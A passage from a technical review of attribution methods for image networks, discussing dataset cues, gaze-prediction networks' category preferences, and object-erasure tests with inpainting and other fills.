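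*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* changes the training data in a more controlled way. A network trained on birds and cars had concepts specific to car models that a network trained only on birds lacked. Two other car concepts seemed to depend mainly on the car's colour rather than its model, a difference that would be lost if a mask labelled both kinds of concept "car".

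None of these studies computes a category profile, so they don't show whether current networks trained on different datasets would spread their attribution differently over the same street scene.

### Cues that no category score can show

Two networks can have the same category profile and still use different cues inside the same masks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures how much accuracy drops when colour, texture or shape is suppressed in test pictures. On ordinary photographs, networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture than networks pretrained on ImageNet. The effect was clearest for flowers, where a network trained from scratch kept fairly high accuracy even when the shapes were badly disturbed. Two such networks might both put 80% of their attribution on the flower, one because of the petals' colour and the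 other because of their outline.

Other cues don't belong to any object. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained three networks to tell which of three large collections of web pictures (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In an earlier study of the same task, people were right 45% of the time, and a network with only 7,000 parameters was right 72% of the time. The cue is probably simple, because such a small network can use it, and hard to see, because people did so much worse.

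Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the networks tell the datasets apart by the pictures' original resolution. Typical picture sizes differ among the three collections, and software resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before the network processes it. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To test this explanation, the researchers generated textures without any content, so no object could account for the networks' answers. Of 1,000 such textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a typical size for CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

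In another test, the researchers shrank every picture to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, which makes the traces more alike. Accuracy fell to 68–72%. This is weaker evidence because shrinking also destroys real detail. A cleaner test compared DataComp pictures with copies that a program had enlarged to a higher resolution. A network learned to tell them apart with 95% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, even though the pictures and their copies show the same things. The program may have left its own traces, but those wouldn't belong to an object either.

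If a network relies on traces of resizing, its attribution map will assign them to some part of the image. These traces are probably strongest where a photograph has fine detail, so the attribution would fall on lettering, brickwork and leaves rather than on clear sky. The profile would then show plausible-looking high scores for signs and buildings.

These networks had learned to identify which collection an image came from, so the experiments don't show that ordinary classifiers use resolution. Resolution helps a network trained on one dataset only if the images' original sizes differ between labels. The risk that a network will rely on resolution is greatest when each label has its own source, as in the Tokyo and Pittsburgh study, where identifying the city was the same task as identifying the collection.

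The collections also differ in what their pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by content, using the activations of DINOv2 and no information about where each picture came from. The groups matched the collections 47% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The correctly matched pictures mostly showed people, clothes and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC. Training on YFCC would therefore expose a network to buildings and cars more often than training on CC, and this difference in objects could change the network's category profile.

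To separate the two kinds of difference, researchers can process all training photographs the same way, for example by shrinking them to one small size and enlarging them again, and then retrain the networks. If the distance between the profiles drops to that between training runs, the original difference probably came from image processing or from detail that the shrinking removed. If the distance stays the same, traces of resizing are unlikely to explain it, but differences in cameras or colour processing still could.

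## Category preferences in networks that predict human gaze

Some networks learn to predict where people look in a photograph instead of what it shows. Their training data usually come from volunteers who view photographs while a device records their fixations, the points where their eyes rest. For a new photograph, the network returns a map with high values where it predicts many fixations. Researchers call this a saliency map, but that is also a common name for an attribution map, so "gaze map" is less confusing.

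An attribution map explains an output, such as the Tokyo score, whereas a gaze map is the output. Suppose a photograph shows a footballer looking at a ball. A gaze network might predict fixations on the ball because of the direction of the player's eyes. The gaze map would then be bright on the ball, but an attribution map for that prediction would be bright on the eyes. A high category score for balls in the gaze map means that the network predicts that people will look at balls, but it does not show which cue the network used.

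Category scores also work for predicted gaze maps, because computing them requires only a map and object masks. Gaze maps have the advantage that researchers can compare them with people's recorded fixations. Computing the same score from those fixations shows whether the network favours a category more than people do.

### Heads, text and vehicles

Most gaze networks are first trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on gaze data. In *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) measured how fine-tuning changes a network's response to different categories. They used OSIE, a set of 700 photographs that 15 people had viewed without any task. They labelled the region of each cluster of fixations by hand as one of 12 categories, including person head, animal head, text, vehicle and food. A sign that nobody looked at has no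 labelled region, so it can't affect the score for text.

Their network consisted of the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and one added layer that combines the last 512 feature maps into a gaze map. They fine-tuned it on the 10,000 training photographs of SALICON, a large gaze dataset. To score a map, they used the normalised scanpath saliency:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

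S is the map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and F is the set of fixated pixels. A score of 0 means the map is no higher at the fixations than elsewhere, and a score of 2 means it is two standard deviations above its mean there. He and colleagues computed this score for every feature map in a layer, using only the fixations in regions of one category, and averaged the ten highest scores. The result therefore describes feature maps inside the network, but categories that scored high there also tended to score high in the gaze map (rank correlation 0.96).

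The table compares the last convolutional layer before and after four layers were fine-tuned. The first column of numbers is for a layer three steps earlier in the network, before fine-tuning.

| Category | Earlier layer, before | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person head | 3.46 | 1.21 | 3.38 |
| Animal head | 2.93 | 2.04 | 3.08 |
| Vehicle | 2.71 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| Food | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
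| Text | 2.40 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

In the last layer, the score for people's heads nearly tripled, while the score for text rose by 14%. The highest score for text was 1.38, with five layers fine-tuned. Even the feature map that responded most to text after fine-tuning responded more strongly to heads.

The ImageNet network already had good detectors for both heads and text in the earlier layer. Fine-tuning brought the last layer's score for heads almost back to the earlier layer's level, but left its score for text at about half the earlier level. The network therefore only had to preserve its existing information about heads through to the last layer. *What Catches the Eye?*, a 2018 study of similar networks, also found that the parts most predictive of gaze respond to recognisable things such as dogs, motorbikes and hair, and attributed the networks' success to such content.

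NSS also depends on how concentrated a map is. If a map is 1 on 20% of the photograph and 0 elsewhere, and all fixations fall on the bright part, its NSS is 2. If the bright part covers only 5%, the NSS is 4.4. Sharper feature maps could therefore explain some of the general rise, but probably not the large gap between heads and text.

He and colleagues also claim that the network responds to faces whether or not they stand out in the photograph. Their evidence is that the absolute gap between predicted and real scores was largest for heads. The claim may be true, but this measurement can't establish it, because an absolute gap doesn't show whether the network predicted too much or too little, and their regions leave out every head that nobody looked at.

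### The same photographs with a different task

Fine-tuning on SALICON changes both the task and the photographs. To find out which change matters, He and colleagues selected 6,107 SALICON photographs that had gaze data and gave each a scene label. They then fine-tuned the last convolutional layer on these photographs twice, once to predict gaze and once to recognise scenes.

| Category | Before | After gaze training | After scene training |
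|---|---|---|---|
| Person head | 1.21 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| Animal head | 2.04 | 2.32 | 1.54 |
| Vehicle | 1.53 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| Text | 1.10 | 1.44 | 0.83 |

Preferences for all 12 categories rose with gaze training and fell with scene training. If the photographs had caused these changes, the preferences should have shifted in the same direction in both networks, so this is good evidence that the task caused them.

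The size of the gap is less informative. He and colleagues trained the gaze network to maximise NSS, so a rise in NSS is to be expected. The scene network ended in three fully connected layers, which can use a feature wherever it appears, so training didn't require its activity to fall exactly where people look. The experiment also doesn't show how much a different set of photographs would change the preference for heads over text, because both networks used the same set.

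The scene network's average activity hardly matched human gaze, with an NSS of 0.12 when the network classified the scene correctly and 0.11 when it didn't. Averaging over all feature maps ignores how much each one contributes to the network's answer, so the result isn't an attribution map. Still, the low scores are a reason to be wary of using human gaze as the standard for a scene classifier's explanations.

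### Splitting a gaze prediction into weighted categories

The 12 categories of He and colleagues cover only things that people looked at. Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2023), in *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?*, wanted to include things that people avoid, such as sky. They added 1,000 adjustable patterns, called bases, near the end of a gaze network. At each place i in the photograph, the network compares its features V_i with every basis B_j:

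$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(V_i \cdot B_j)$$

The result is between 0 and 1, and a high value means that basis j is present at place i. Chen and colleagues first trained the network and the bases together to predict gaze. They then froze everything and trained a new final layer that predicts the gaze map S directly from the bases:

$$S_i = \sum_j W_j\, \alpha_{ij}$$

A basis with a positive weight W_j raises the predicted gaze wherever it is present, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

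The bases have no names at this point. To name them, the researchers used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around objects, parts, attributes and actions. They kept the top 20% of each basis's map and measured its overlap with each label's boxes (shared area divided by combined area). For each basis, they used only the five labels with the best overlap. The weight of label p is then

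$$I_p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j W_j\, O_{jp}$$

where O_jp is the overlap. If a basis with weight 2 overlaps "face" by 0.3 and another with weight −1 overlaps it by 0.1, the total for "face" is 0.5. The divisor Z scales the results so that the largest positive label gets 1 and the most negative gets −1.

In DINet, a network trained on SALICON to predict gaze, the weights were positive for faces, noses, snowboarding, goggles, animals, vehicles and text, and negative for overcast sky, pavement, carpet and bathrooms. A category's share of a gaze map can't show this difference, because it can't fall below zero.

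The weights W_j are part of the network's calculation, so they do more than describe where the map is bright. The category names are less reliable, because a basis that responds to faces will also overlap boxes for "beard" and perhaps "having a meeting", and each of these labels then gets some of the weight. Since every network's top label is scaled to 1, the weight for faces can also fall from 0.8 to 0.6 just because the top label became stronger.

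### What changes with the dataset and the viewers

Chen and colleagues used these weights for four comparisons. They trained a separate DINet for every condition, so no comparison changes only the test photographs while keeping the same trained network.

| Comparison | What differed in the training data | Main difference in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SALICON, OSIE and MIT | Photographs, viewers and recording | More weight on social cues, such as faces, with OSIE. Less with MIT, where vehicles were also more negative |
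| Viewers with and without autism | Viewers | Much less weight on actions with autism, and a strong positive weight on a mixed group that includes "digital" and "metal" |
| Positive, negative and neutral pictures | Photographs | More weight on social cues and actions with emotional pictures |
| Viewing for 0.5, 3 and 5 seconds | Time of recording | Actions and social cues dominate early, while vehicles, animals and colours gain later |

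The autism and viewing-time comparisons are the easiest to interpret, because each uses a single dataset and the photographs are unlikely to explain the differences. Chen and colleagues relate the low weight on actions to difficulties with joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). Both groups' networks gave social cues a high weight.

The emotion comparison is weaker because pictures that evoke strong feelings may contain more people, or show them larger, than neutral pictures do. The weights could then differ even if viewers reacted to every face the same way.

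Comparing SALICON, OSIE and MIT has the same problem and several more. SALICON's participants moved a mouse over each picture, which is cheaper to record than eye movements. In *Saliency Revisited*, Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) compared mouse and eye data for the same OSIE photographs. The two agreed well overall (correlation 0.94), but participants spent more time on text and emotional faces when their eyes were tracked, and more on things to smell, taste or touch when they used a mouse. When the researchers trained one network design on each kind of data, the version trained on eye movements predicted gaze on faces better. The recording method could therefore partly explain the higher weight on social cues with OSIE, as well as the low text scores that He and colleagues found, since they also fine-tuned on SALICON.

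Gaze datasets also differ in ways that have little to do with object categories. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) trained a network on four gaze datasets and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. On average, it predicted fixations better than a map of the dataset's usual fixation positions by 0.77 bits per fixation, compared with 1.03 for a network trained on all five. Adjusting fewer than 20 of the network's parameters to the new dataset, while leaving more than 26,000 unchanged, raised the average to 0.97, closing about three quarters of the gap. The adjusted parameters control things like how strongly people favour the centre of the picture, how widely fixations scatter and which object sizes matter.

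This is a reason to be cautious about Chen and colleagues' weights. If heads are usually near the centre in one dataset and people tend to look at the centre, a network could give heads a high weight even if viewers don't care more about heads. Kümmerer and colleagues suspect that differences in category preferences account for some of the remaining gap, but they didn't test this.

Chen and colleagues also describe only one DINet per condition, so small differences in the weights may be no larger than those between repeated training runs.

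### Whose preferences are they?

People differ a lot in what they look at. In *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes*, 103 people viewed 700 photographs, and their tendency to fixate faces varied about twofold and their tendency to fixate eyes about tenfold. Linka and de Haas (2020) found in *OSIEshort* that such differences are consistent enough to estimate using 40 to 100 pictures per person. De Haas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in samples from three countries in *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions*.

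Category preferences in human gaze also change with age. Linka, Karimpur and de Haas (2025), in *Protracted development of gaze behaviour*, recorded 6,720 museum visitors aged 5 to 72 looking at 40 photographs. The share of viewing time on text rose from about 6% at ages 5–6 to 17% at ages 15–16. The share on faces fell from 42% to 38% by ages 11–12, but the share of first fixations landing on faces rose over the same years. A network trained on young children's gaze should therefore give text a lower score than one trained on adults' gaze. Its score for faces could be higher or lower, depending on which fixations it was trained on.

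Chen and colleagues also trained three network designs on the same SALICON gaze data. One of them, TranSalNet, gave more weight to text and clothing than the others and a less negative weight to sky. Since the gaze data were identical, this difference must come from the networks or their training rather than from the viewers.

Changing only the test pictures can reveal more of the network's own preferences. He and colleagues tested trained gaze networks on 80 drawn arrays in which one item stands out, such as a tilted bar among upright ones. They scored each predicted gaze map by how many standard deviations its value at the odd item was above the map's average. Three deep networks scored between 1.19 and 1.66, while two older programs that detect contrast scored 2.57 and 3.65. Nobody recorded eye movements for these arrays, but people notice such items easily. The middle layers of VGG-16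 responded to the odd item, but the response was mostly gone by the last layer. Training on photographs of everyday scenes probably does little to preserve it.

In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) tested DeepGaze IIE, a leading gaze network, on 18 pairs of photographs that look similar but mean different things. The fixation maps of 45 viewers changed a lot within a pair (median correlation 0.25), while the network's maps hardly changed (0.95). The viewers had to describe the scenes, which may have made them more sensitive to meaning than the people whose gaze the network was trained on, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

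Yet DeepGaze IIE is good at picking the object people look at most. On the 40 museum photographs, people looked at its highest-scoring object for at least as long as they looked at the object picked by any other method in the study. Its picks were better when Wen and colleagues scored each object by the highest value inside its mask instead of the mean, probably because people look at one part of an object rather than all of it.

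The broad order of the categories, with faces far above pavement, seems to come from the viewers, but the network itself applies that order too rigidly. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) describes deep gaze networks as good at detecting faces and text but still needing to learn relative importance, such as which road sign is the most informative.

Scoring the network's map and people's fixations on the same new photographs can separate the two for a particular category. Tavakoli and colleagues did something close to this on OSIE with a network trained on eye movements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the network scored 0.65 for faces and 0.59 for text, compared with 0.79 and 0.71 for human fixation maps. The network fell short by a similar amount on both, so these scores show no particular weakness on text. That fits the suspicion that mouse data lowered the text scores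 of He and colleagues, although the two studies used different networks and measures.

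## Testing a score by removing the object

Researchers can check a gaze network's category scores against recorded fixations. Classifiers have no comparable record, so researchers have to erase the object and measure how much the output changes. This removal effect often doesn't match the category score, but a mismatch doesn't always mean the score is wrong.

### A bed or a lamp

Suppose a network reports "bedroom" if it finds a bed or a lamp. Let b be 1 if the photograph shows a bed and 0 if it doesn't, and let l be the same for a lamp. The bedroom score is

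$$f_{\text{or}} = b + l - bl$$

The score is 1 if a photograph contains a bed, a lamp or both, and 0 if it contains neither. When both are present, removing only one leaves the score at 1 because the other is still there. Removing both lowers it to 0.

An attribution map may still credit both objects. Integrated Gradients, with an empty room as the baseline, fades in the bed and the lamp together, so b and l both equal α at every step. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − l, or 1 − α, which averages ½ over the path, so the bed gets ½. By symmetry, the lamp also gets ½.

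A different network outputs "bedroom" only if it finds both a bed and a lamp, with the score f = bl. The gradient with respect to b is l, which equals α, and its average is again ½. The map is the same, but removing either object now lowers the score to 0.

| | "Bed or lamp" network | "Bed and lamp" network |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to bed, lamp | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Score with both objects | 1 | 1 |
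| Score without the bed | 1 | 0 |
| Score without the lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Score without either | 0 | 0 |

If every photograph shows both objects, removing one object at a time can distinguish these networks, but averaging over more photographs can't. Removing only the bed or only the lamp can't distinguish the "bed or lamp" network from one that ignores both and recognises bedrooms by their curtains, because the score stays at 1 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires removing the bed and lamp together. A photograph with ten objects has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations to remove, so researchers have to limit their tests to single objects and a few likely substitutes.

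### Erasing objects from whole datasets

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured how much networks depend on an object's neighbours by erasing one object category at a time. They slightly widened masks drawn by people and used an inpainting network to fill the hole with plausible background. They erased only objects that cover less than 30% of the picture, because inpainting works badly on large objects, where the network has to invent most of the picture.

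Their classifier gives a separate score for each of the 80 object categories in COCO. Take a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. The keyboard score should be higher when the keyboard is there and the monitor is gone than when the keyboard itself is gone. In general, for an object c and any context object j in photograph I,

$$S_c(I-j) \ge S_c(I-c)$$

S_c is the score for c, and the minus sign means "with this object erased". If the inequality fails, losing a neighbour lowers the score more than losing the object itself. The violation rate is the fraction of photographs containing c in which this happens for at least one neighbour:

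$$V^{\min}(c) = \frac{\#\{I : \min_j S_c(I-j) < S_c(I-c)\}}{\#\{I : c \in I\}}$$

A milder version, V^mean, replaces the minimum with the average over all neighbours.

Averaged over the categories, V^min was 34% and V^mean was 24%. Computer mice had a V^min of about 95%, although the classifier's average precision for them was high, at 0.88. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and 1.99 with the keyboard in place and the monitors erased. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high precision and few violations. Shetty and colleagues think the violations come from small objects that usually appear with a larger, more easily detected one, which fits these examples.

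V^min probably exaggerates the problem in crowded photographs. It counts the worst result among all neighbours, so a photograph of a desk with eight objects has more chances to fail by accident than one with two. V^mean avoids this. Neither rate measures the size of a violation, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as the gap of 2.68 in the keyboard example.

#### How removing one category changes the segmentation of another

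The same study tested UperNet, a segmentation network trained on ADE20K. For each category i, the researchers computed the overlap between the predicted and true areas (the shared area divided by the combined area) before and after erasing category j. They then counted how often it changed by at least a threshold α:

$$AR(i,j) = \frac{\#\{I : |\Delta \text{IoU}_{ij}| \ge \alpha\}}{\#\{I : i,j \in I\}}$$

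ΔIoU is the change in overlap. The result is a matrix with a row for each affected category and a column for each erased one. Most entries were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Erasing the plant changed the segmentation of the pot in 50% of photographs, often because the network relabelled the empty pot as a rubbish bin. Erasing cars changed the segmentation of roads in 21% of photographs and of pavements in 22%. Of the categories for which the study gives figures, pillows were the most sensitive. Erasing the object that affected them most changed their segmentation in 53% of photographs.

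Shetty and colleagues consider the pot case harmless and the road case dangerous, since a self-driving car has to find the road when there is no other traffic. The matrix doesn't show this difference. It uses the absolute change, so it counts improvements as well as losses. For instance, erasing armchairs improved the segmentation of chairs and sofas, presumably because there was less to confuse them with.

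The editing itself might have caused some of these changes. Shetty and colleagues argue against this by pointing to the many near-zero entries, since a general problem with inpainting should have affected every category. In a few photographs, they also mirrored the object's mask and inpainted that region instead, leaving the object in place, and the segmentation stayed almost the same.

This is good evidence against a general artefact but weaker evidence against a local one. If the inpainting network fills the space under an erased car with a texture that resembles paving stones, the overlap would fall only for roads and pavements, and a mirrored mask that lands on a house wouldn't reveal the problem. Unedited photographs give better support. The overlap for roads was 0.86 in 258 photographs with cars and 0.68 in 149 without, and for pavements it was 0.67 and 0.40. Streets without cars may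 be harder for other reasons, such as being unpaved, but the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

#### Training on the edited photographs

Shetty and colleagues then added edited photographs to the training data, so that the classifier would train on keyboards without monitors and vice versa. In one version, they erased a random object and trained as usual. In another, they also penalised every violation of the inequality. UnRel is a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual surroundings.

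| Training | V^min | V^mean | Average precision, COCO | Average precision, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random object erased | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Erased, with penalty | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

As expected, the penalty reduced violations the most, because it optimises almost the same quantity that V^min measures. For computer mice, V^min fell from 95% to under 36%. But the version without the penalty did better on UnRel, which contains unedited photographs, so a lower violation rate doesn't guarantee a matching gain on such images.

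For segmentation, choosing the erased object at random lowered the average overlap from 0.377 to 0.320, because this often erased beds, sofas and mountains, which are hard to inpaint. The best version raised the overlap from 0.377 to 0.385. It mostly erased categories that the network already segmented well, and penalised the network for still detecting them in the erased area. In photographs without cars, the overlap rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for roads and from 0.40 to 0.46 for pavements. This training reduced the dependence on cars, but much of it remained.

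### Keeping the object and removing everything else

The reverse intervention keeps the object and removes its context. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, did this with ten image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers called features. They averaged the features at the object's position and searched for the most similar object among about 845,000 from COCO. A search succeeded if the best match came from another picture and belonged to the same category as the original object. They ran about 3,200 searches with the full image, then repeated them with everything outside the object's mask painted grey.

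As a second test, they trained a simple classifier on features from full images to predict the 80 categories, then applied it to both versions. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder | Search, full image | Search, object only | Search accuracy retained | Classifier, full image | Classifier, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G/14 | 88.2 | 59.3 | 67 | 91.7 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68.2 | 45.0 | 66 | 80.0 | 49.7 |
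| DINOv3-L | 79.8 | 47.8 | 60 | 87.1 | 50.8 |
| ViT-L | 75.1 | 44.2 | 59 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| MAE ViT-L | 24.1 | 13.7 | 57 | 58.3 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP2-512 | 85.8 | 47.1 | 55 | 90.0 | 53.4 |
| SigLIP2-L | 81.2 | 40.7 | 50 | 87.4 | 48.8 |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 76.7 | 37.0 | 48 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 56.0 | 18.0 | 32 | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66.3 | 18.5 | 28 | 75.3 | 24.2 |

Every encoder lost roughly a third of its search accuracy or more. The percentage retained makes an encoder that was poor to begin with look better than it is. MAE, for example, retains 57% in the search, where its full-image accuracy is only 24.1%, but about 40% with the classifier. Losses were greatest for small objects. On average, the encoders retained 20% of their search accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third.

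Meivar and Avidan used only the features at the object's position, so those features must already contain information about the context. This makes Grad-CAM maps harder to interpret, because Grad-CAM also assigns attribution to the positions of features deep inside the network. A bright patch on a frisbee may partly reflect the grass around it, and the frisbee's category score then includes information from the grass.

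The losses somewhat overstate the value of context, because a grey surround is also context. With the scene gone, a bench matched an aeroplane and a frisbee matched a cake. A third of the searches that failed only after the scene was removed ended at a kite, which usually appears against plain sky. For DINOv2-G, the features of objects in failed searches became slightly more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of their own category.

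To avoid an artificial fill, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects from another dataset into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten encoders, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as it had with a grey fill. The grey fill therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a random scene isn't neutral because it adds misleading context. They also caution that the drop in accuracy measures dependence on context but doesn't show that the dependence is bad.

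### Weighting concept maps by the effect of removal

A removal effect can also go into the attribution map itself. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, built such maps for concepts like "yellow beak". A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a promptable segmenter marks them in example pictures. The method compares the network's activity on these regions with its activity on regions showing other concepts, which gives a pattern for each concept. For a new picture, it finds where the pattern occurs and multiplies the result by LRP relevance. Each concept map then gets a weight:

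$$w_k = \frac{p(x)-p(x \setminus k)}{p(x)+\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, p(x) is the probability of the class for the original picture, p(x∖k) is the probability after setting the pixels of concept k to zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If zeroing the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps, so a concept disappears from it if removing that concept doesn't change the probability, even if the concept received relevance.

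Weighting concepts by single removals would fail for the "bed or lamp" network. Removing either object alone leaves the probability unchanged, so both weights are zero and the final map is empty, even though the network relies only on these two objects. The method filters out redundant concepts as well as irrelevant ones.

On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, the method did slightly better than the best of eight other attribution methods in the deletion test (8.49 against 9.53, where lower is better) and the insertion test (59.11 against 58.03, where higher is better). The tests aren't fully independent evidence, because they mask pixels and measure the change in probability, which is also how the method gets its weights.

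FunnyBirds provides a more useful result for category scores. It is a benchmark of computer-drawn birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The drawing program can leave out one part and draw the rest of the picture normally, so there is no hole to fill. The benchmark adds up the attribution on each part, which amounts to a category score, and computes the rank correlation ρ between these sums and the drops in the class score when each part is missing. The benchmark score is (1 + ρ)/2, averaged over the test pictures. Elisha and colleagues got 0.64 for their method and 0.56 for Grad-CAM, which correspond to average correlations of only 0.28 and 0.12.

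Even with perfect masks and clean removals, the part with the most attribution is often not the part whose removal matters most. Poor attribution maps probably explain some of this. Redundancy may explain some of the rest, because if the network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing one of them will have little effect.

### What to put in place of the object

Unless a picture is computer-drawn, removing an object leaves a hole that has to be filled with something. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) blacked out objects to measure how much each internal feature of a network changed, but notes that blacking out pixels is not an intervention on the scene. Removing a car from the actual scene would also remove its shadow and its reflection in a shop window, and would reveal the road beneath it.

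**Grey or black fill** is easy to reproduce, but the network responds to the fill as well as to the object's absence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 began to predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and once a quarter of the picture was gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. The predicted label changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. In another test, removing random regions changed the predictions about as often as removing the regions an attribution method ranked highest.

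When an object is masked out, the outline of the hole can reveal what was there. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested masks whose shape gives away the object in this way. A model may still classify a grey silhouette of a bed as a bed. A flat colour can also fail to hide the object's pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that filling with the dataset's average colour hardly changes a pixel that was already close to it. A grey road could therefore look almost the same after masking.

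**Blur** avoids hard edges and flat patches but leaves colours and rough shapes behind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers blur and inpainting good candidates for encoding missing information, though for blur this depends on how much information survives. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept a small part of each picture and filled the rest with either grey or a heavily blurred copy. For a spaniel, the probability of the right class was 0.34 with grey and 0.93 with blur. For a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 0.26 with grey and 1.00 with blur. The comparison favours blur because the method used blur when choosing which parts to keep, but the visible pixels were the same in both cases.

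Meivar and Avidan tested how much information blur leaves in an image. When they blurred the surround, DINOv2-G and DINOv3-L retained 76.2% and 72.2% of their search accuracy. When they instead shuffled the surrounding pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout, the models retained 62.8% and 55.2%. Blurring an object is likely to understate the effect of removing it, because a blurred bed is still a large pale rectangle in the middle of the room.

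**Inpainting** comes closest to a real photograph without the object, but the new pixels are made up. The surroundings often suggest what is missing. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) trains a model to predict from the context which objects belong in a region, and proposes using it to guess what a manipulated picture originally showed. A capable inpainting network might make the same guess and paint a new bed between the bedside tables. Running a segmentation network on the edited picture would reveal the new bed, but not a shadow left over from the original one.

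Cropping the photograph to exclude the object adds no artificial pixels. But it removes everything else on that side of the room, and enlarging the crop to the network's input size makes the remaining objects bigger. Herranz and colleagues found that recognition depends strongly on object size, so the bedroom score could rise because the lamp is larger or fall because the wardrobe is gone. Cropping suits objects near the edge of the picture, and it needs a control crop of the same size that keeps the object.

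Some networks can be tested without a fill. A vision transformer processes a picture as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to remove. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one. For convolutional networks, *Towards Improved Input Masking* proposes layer masking, which tracks the hole from layer to layer and discards activity that comes from it. ResNet-50's predictions changed much less with this method than with black or grey fill. Retraining on pictures with holes also reduces the problem, but then the experiment tests a different network.

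Elisha and colleagues replaced the removed areas with black, two kinds of noise, blur or random patches from other pictures, and the gaps between attribution methods varied by less than 2%. This suggests that the choice of replacement has little effect on comparisons between attribution methods. Comparisons between beds and lamps are less secure, because removing these objects leaves holes of different sizes and shapes, and the resulting artefacts may not cancel out.

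### Pairing each category score with a removal effect

The following procedure combines the mirrored-mask control of Shetty and colleagues with the comparison used in FunnyBirds.

1. Choose the photographs, the output score and the categories in advance. For each category, keep only photographs where it covers less than 30% of the picture and leaves room for a control region elsewhere. Compute its category score on these same photographs.
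2. Erase every instance of the category by inpainting, with the mask widened by a few pixels. Run a segmentation network on the result, discard photographs where the object is still there or a new one has appeared, and report how many were discarded.
3. Record the drop in the raw output score, the drop in probability and whether the label changed. With two classes, a fall in the score difference from 9 to 7 only lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.9991, so probability alone can hide a large effect.
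4. Move the same mask to a random place where it doesn't touch the object, inpaint that region and record the drop. Repeat this about ten times per photograph. Random regions often land on bare wall, as the random rectangles in the geolocation study did on empty sky, so a stricter control also erases an unrelated object of similar size.
5. Subtract the average control drop from the object's drop in each photograph, and average over photographs:

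$$E_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[D_p(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{r_k}(x)\Big]$$

D_p is the drop after erasing category p, D_{r_k} is the drop for the k-th random region, K is the number of random regions per photograph, and n is the number of photographs. Resampling whole photographs gives a confidence interval.
6. Compare the share of attribution with E_p, and the area-normalised score with E_p divided by the fraction of the picture that the category covers.
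7. Erase likely substitutes together, especially when a category has a high score and a small effect. In the control for a pair, move both masks.
8. Repeat the measurement with another fill, and treat an effect that appears with only one fill as a possible artefact.

In an invented example for the output "bedroom", the results might look like this. The drops are in units of the raw score.

| Erased | Share of attribution | Drop | Drop for random regions | Net effect |
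|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lamp | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Curtain | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Bed and lamp | 0.55 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Erasing any region of the curtain's size and shape causes the same drop of 0.6, so without the control the curtain would wrongly seem to matter twice as much as the lamp. Erasing the bed and the lamp separately has small effects that add up to 0.5, but erasing both together has a net effect of 2.4. Only the joint removal showed that their shares of attribution were a better guide to this network than either single removal.
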